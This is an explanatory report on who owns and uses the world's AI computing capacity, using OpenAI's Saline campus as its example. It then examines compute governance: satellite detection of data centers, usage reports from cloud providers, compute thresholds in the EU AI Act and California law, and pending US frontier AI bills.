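Oracle is one of the smaller of the five largest US owners of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounted for 7% to 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Since Nvidia's chips make up a little over 60% of the world total, Oracle probably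 bought around 5% of the capacity sold that year.

OpenAI hardly appears in ownership figures because these count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. By use, it probably ranked first at the end of 2025, with about 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have led. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of all operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran workloads such as the recommendation systems behind social media feeds and advertising.

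Supply is the most concentrated of the three. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data. Broadcom, a fast-growing competitor to Nvidia, makes Google's chips. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

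Most of the capacity planned for Saline and the other Stargate sites will arrive in 2027 and 2028, and the world total is growing fast. Dividing the planned capacity by the 2025 total of about 20 million H100e therefore gives badly misleading shares: 14% for Saline and nearly 90% for all seven Stargate sites announced in 2025. The world total tripled in 2025, which means buyers acquired about 13 million H100e that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the total would be roughly 340 million H100e by the end of 2028, with Saline at just under 1% and the seven sites at about 5%. Even if sales stayed at their 2025 level, Saline's share would be only about 5%.

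### Whether more compute secures a lead

OpenAI calls compute "one of the real strategic advantages in AI". It has also told investors that it has far more compute than Anthropic, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

Compute is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and were still not buying enough to meet demand. By May, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Anthropic was so short of capacity that it agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, up to $15 billion a year for all of the older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2.

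The same deal is evidence that compute does not secure a lead. SpaceXAI had done the largest known training run and built some of the largest sites, but within a year of releasing Grok 4 it was renting chips to a rival whose models were in greater demand. OpenAI had a similar disappointment with GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and got more of the improvement from the later stages of training.

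Compute still mattered for GPT-5, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included. The better methods that let OpenAI train a smaller model came partly from having many chips to experiment with.

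Better methods also spread. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI, so a developer with fewer chips can soon afford performance that only the leader could afford before. In October 2026, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is a short delay given how little of the world's compute Chinese companies own, though followers benefit from knowing what worked.

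OpenAI's lead in compute is shrinking. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 70% as much data center power, by OpenAI's internal estimate, yet Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the next three months. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in the whole year. If both trends held, Anthropic would be spending more than OpenAI by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's building plans that financing is not the most immediate limit on growth.

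Training data may limit how much developers gain from larger runs. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2028 will use 15 times as much compute as those of 2026, and that a more efficient design could make the gain equivalent to 30 times as much. But developers will have less than a quarter of the fresh data such a model would ideally need, and repeating old data helps less, so the real gain may be closer to 20 times. By 2031, the largest models would need about 15 times as much fresh data as developers will have. These are one person's rough projections, and a new training method could make them wrong.

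A developer needs a great deal of compute to stay at the frontier, but having the most has not been enough to lead. This could change as AI does more of the research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. If such agents can do most of the work of finding better methods, a developer with twice the chips can run twice as many agents, and a lead in compute could become self-reinforcing. GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 came before most of this growth, so they are weak evidence about that case.

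### Rivalry and its limits

A few companies could still control who gets to build frontier models, even if none of them can secure a lasting lead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mostly from the five largest owners. Some of those owners run their own AI labs and could favor them when chips are short.

The users of compute may become more concentrated too. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and that their capacity grows a third faster than the world total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates that today's energy supply could support far more machine computation than people use, and treats access to that computation as a matter of political economy. On that view, outsiders would lack compute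 because of ownership and ability to pay rather than a shortage of energy.

There is also real competition. Since August 2024, Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each had the largest AI data center in the world. OpenAI, which once depended on Microsoft, now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google, so no single provider can easily dictate terms to it. The 80% scenario would also be very expensive. Once the leading developers used most of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to sustain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

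Competition is better at preventing dominance by one company than by a small group. The five largest owners competed hard throughout 2024 and 2025, but their combined share still rose by eight percentage points. Competition among them does little to lower the cost of entry. A newcomer would need either about $40 billion for a campus like Saline or a lease from one of the companies it hoped to compete with.

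## Whether large data centers make AI easier to oversee

The high cost of entry may make AI development easier to monitor, because a government has fewer places to look if only a few companies can afford a campus like Saline. This is the idea behind compute governance, which uses chips, data centers and cloud providers to monitor or regulate AI. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the early case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that chips are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and a supplier can refuse to sell, and running a large number of them takes a conspicuous building and a great deal of power.

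Very few companies make the hardware, too. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, concludes that governments could use this concentration to track every new AI chip from the factory to a data center. If tracking failed, they could halt production. That conclusion covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, which could well be harder to overcome.

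### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can already learn a lot about a site like Saline without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) describes how its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Permits add some detail. For example, diesel generators need air-quality permits, and the applications often include the number of buildings and the owner's name.

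The power estimate usually comes from the cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling capacity has to be close to its IT power. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI then divides the IT power by the power needed per chip, including the rest of the server, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that by the chips' rated speed to get computing capacity. It often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

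Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 either way, which would mean a range of roughly 700 to 1,400 megawatts for a finished site with Saline's planned 988 megawatts.

Epoch AI made a larger error at Abilene, where it estimated in April 2026 that 0.6 gigawatts of facility power was running. It halved that figure after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts of IT power was operational, or about 0.3 gigawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) attributes the lower figure to two working buildings. The estimate of 147 megawatts of facility power per building was consistent with this, since two buildings would draw 294 megawatts. Epoch AI had mainly misjudged when the next buildings would start running. Satellite images can show a finished roof and a row of fans, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the chips inside are switched on, and in this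 case outsiders found out because Oracle chose to publish a number.

Even a perfect estimate of a data center's capacity would not show what its chips are doing. Data centers typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, and one site can run many jobs for several customers. From the outside, Saline would look much the same whether OpenAI was training a new model there or answering questions from ChatGPT users. The survey also has large gaps. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

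### Why small sites are harder to find

To enforce a limit on AI development, governments would have to find existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. Chips in gigawatt-scale data centers are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips. Saline will have about 100 times that much power.

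Once governments know about a site, they could also send inspectors to install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work that a developer had declared. If these checks left too much doubt, the authorities could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this combination to be enough, although some of the methods are unfinished. The checks would require access to the building and could not be done by satellite.

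Below 10 megawatts, data centers start to look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. Smaller sites are also far more numerous. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, whose automated classifier found every larger site in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, so intelligence agencies may do better. Concealment would make sites of any size harder to find.

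### Oracle as an overseer

The company that runs a data center can see more than a satellite can. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, develops a proposal for cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and tell the government when a customer has used enough compute for a large training run. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include customer checks by compute providers and five include reports on compute use.

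An identity check would add little at Saline, where the customer is already known to be OpenAI. Usage reports would be more useful because they would give a regulator a measure of usage that did not come from OpenAI.

How much Oracle can see depends partly on a contract that is not public. As the operator, it should at least know how many chips are working and how much electricity they use, and probably how much data moves between them. Oracle could probably recognize a long training run, because a large one keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the computing load from serving users rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning would be harder to classify because it mixes training with inference. Oracle could not determine from power and traffic readings what a model could do or whether it was dangerous.

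Oracle would also see only the part of OpenAI's work that it hosts. OpenAI rents from several other cloud providers, so a regulator would have to combine the providers' reports to spot a run that used more than one of them. At the planned 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, OpenAI is leasing directly from the landlord, so there may be no cloud provider to file a report.

Oracle depends so heavily on its contract with OpenAI that it seems very unlikely to cut OpenAI off on its own judgment. Sending usage figures to a regulator is a much smaller demand, especially if the law requires it and imposes serious penalties for not complying. Banks report suspicious payments by valuable customers under that kind of pressure. The government would have to make the decision to stop a training run.

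### Compute thresholds

Regulators also need to decide which developers to watch. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on the model's developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

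At 40% of its projected speed of 5.70 × 10^21 operations per second, Saline would do 2.28 × 10^21 and pass the two thresholds in:

10^25 ÷ (2.28 × 10^21) ≈ 4,390 seconds, or about 73 minutes

10^26 ÷ (2.28 × 10^21) ≈ 43,900 seconds, or about 12 hours.

Passing either threshold will be normal for a training run at a campus like this, and it will also be cheap. If OpenAI pays Oracle about $13 billion a year for Saline, 73 minutes there costs about $1.8 million and 12 hours about $18 million. Smaller customers would pay more per hour, and a real project includes many experiments and failed runs, but by 2028 a well-funded startup could probably afford to pass the EU threshold.

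David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about a draft bill he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft used a threshold of 10^25 operations, which Sacks said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds are meant to select developers for closer scrutiny, not to measure danger. Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute works best as a first filter, followed by tests of the model itself. That is a good answer in OpenAI's case, since regulators would want to examine its models however quickly Saline crossed the threshold. It is less convincing for small developers, because a filter that catches hundreds of them does little to narrow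 down which ones to examine.

Lawmakers can narrow the filter by adding a revenue test. California and New York do this for their category of large frontier developers, and a federal draft would apply a $50 million minimum to all frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lawmakers can also raise the threshold, but that may be slow. A 2025 federal bill with a threshold of 10^26 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the threshold would fall 25-fold relative to the largest runs during a two-year delay.

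A low threshold is also difficult to enforce. In 100 days at 40% utilization, about 15,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations, and about 1,500 could do 10^25. The smaller cluster is well below the size that satellites reliably find. More efficient chips make detection harder, because they do the same computation with less power and so need less of the cooling equipment that satellites detect. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI assumes for Saline, a 10-megawatt site would have the capacity of 29,000 H100s and could pass California's threshold in about 50 days.

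Lawmakers could instead regulate data centers by their computing speed. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" as one with a maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and Saline would have 57 times that capacity. Outsiders can estimate a site's speed far more easily than the size of a training run. But a speed threshold would also cover data centers used only to recommend videos.

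### Other objections

If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less compute each year, regulators who watch only the largest campuses will eventually miss one. The usual reply is that new capabilities tend to appear first at the developers with the most compute, so watching those developers gives everyone else some warning. The warning may be short, because open-weight models have closely followed the best closed ones. Compute governance looks more useful for delaying access to a capability than for preventing it permanently.

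Distributed training is a smaller problem for oversight than it first appears, at least for now, because large sites remain visible even when a developer splits a training run between many of them. A run spread over many small sites would be much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that training methods that need little communication between chips will make limits on compute harder to maintain.

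Thresholds based on the computing power used in training also leave out some of what makes a model powerful. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies on one problem. Neither adds to the training total, though both use chips that a regulator could count. Usage reports from cloud providers could also cover inference, the running of finished models, but the regulator would still have to find out what the model was doing.

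Developers would have good commercial reasons to resist inspections, because details of how they train models are valuable to competitors. Four of the eight proposals include cryptographic proofs, which in principle let a developer show that it followed the rules without handing over its data or model. Reports of only total compute use would reveal even less.

The risk of giving governments too much power is harder to remove. A government that can shut down a dangerous training run can also shut down a company it dislikes or cut off another country. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats chips, electricity and water as tools states can use to build their own power or weaken an adversary's, and cites Iran's targeting of data centers with drones. Oversight could also favor the largest companies, because moving all AI chips into monitored facilities would be easiest for the five US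 owners that already hold most of the world's capacity. Courts and clear legal limits would help, but a government might be slow to give up emergency powers once it had used them. Usage reports are a good place to start because they carry much less of this risk than remote kill switches.

### What Michigan approved and what Congress may require

Saline's approvals covered land, water, electricity and tax, but not the models that OpenAI will train or run there. The agreement preserves 700 acres of farmland, wetlands and forest, and data centers must use 90% renewable power to qualify for Michigan's tax credits, according to TechRepublic's *Michigan Secures 'The Largest Economic Project in History' From OpenAI, Oracle*. A township board is poorly placed to judge an AI model, but local approvals create useful records, such as the power contract on which Epoch AI based its completion date. Because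 the campus gets its electricity from the grid, DTE will also have a record of how much it uses. A campus with its own gas plant may have no utility to provide an independent figure.

Some federal proposals also treat data centers and AI models separately. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed that data centers report their expected electricity and water use at least 180 days before opening, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026). A separate part of his package would require developers to give the government access to frontier models before release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. Senator Bernie Sanders linked the two in March with a bill that would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium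 Act* (2026). In September he and other lawmakers proposed creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently banning superintelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

The three main frontier AI bills pending in December 2026 focus on models and their developers. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

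The SAFE AI Act comes closest to compute governance. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to frontier models. Compute is an obvious input, so the center could presumably require OpenAI to limit how much of a campus like Saline it uses for training. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes due process for companies and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

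Those emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, several months after Saline's developer expects the campus to be running.
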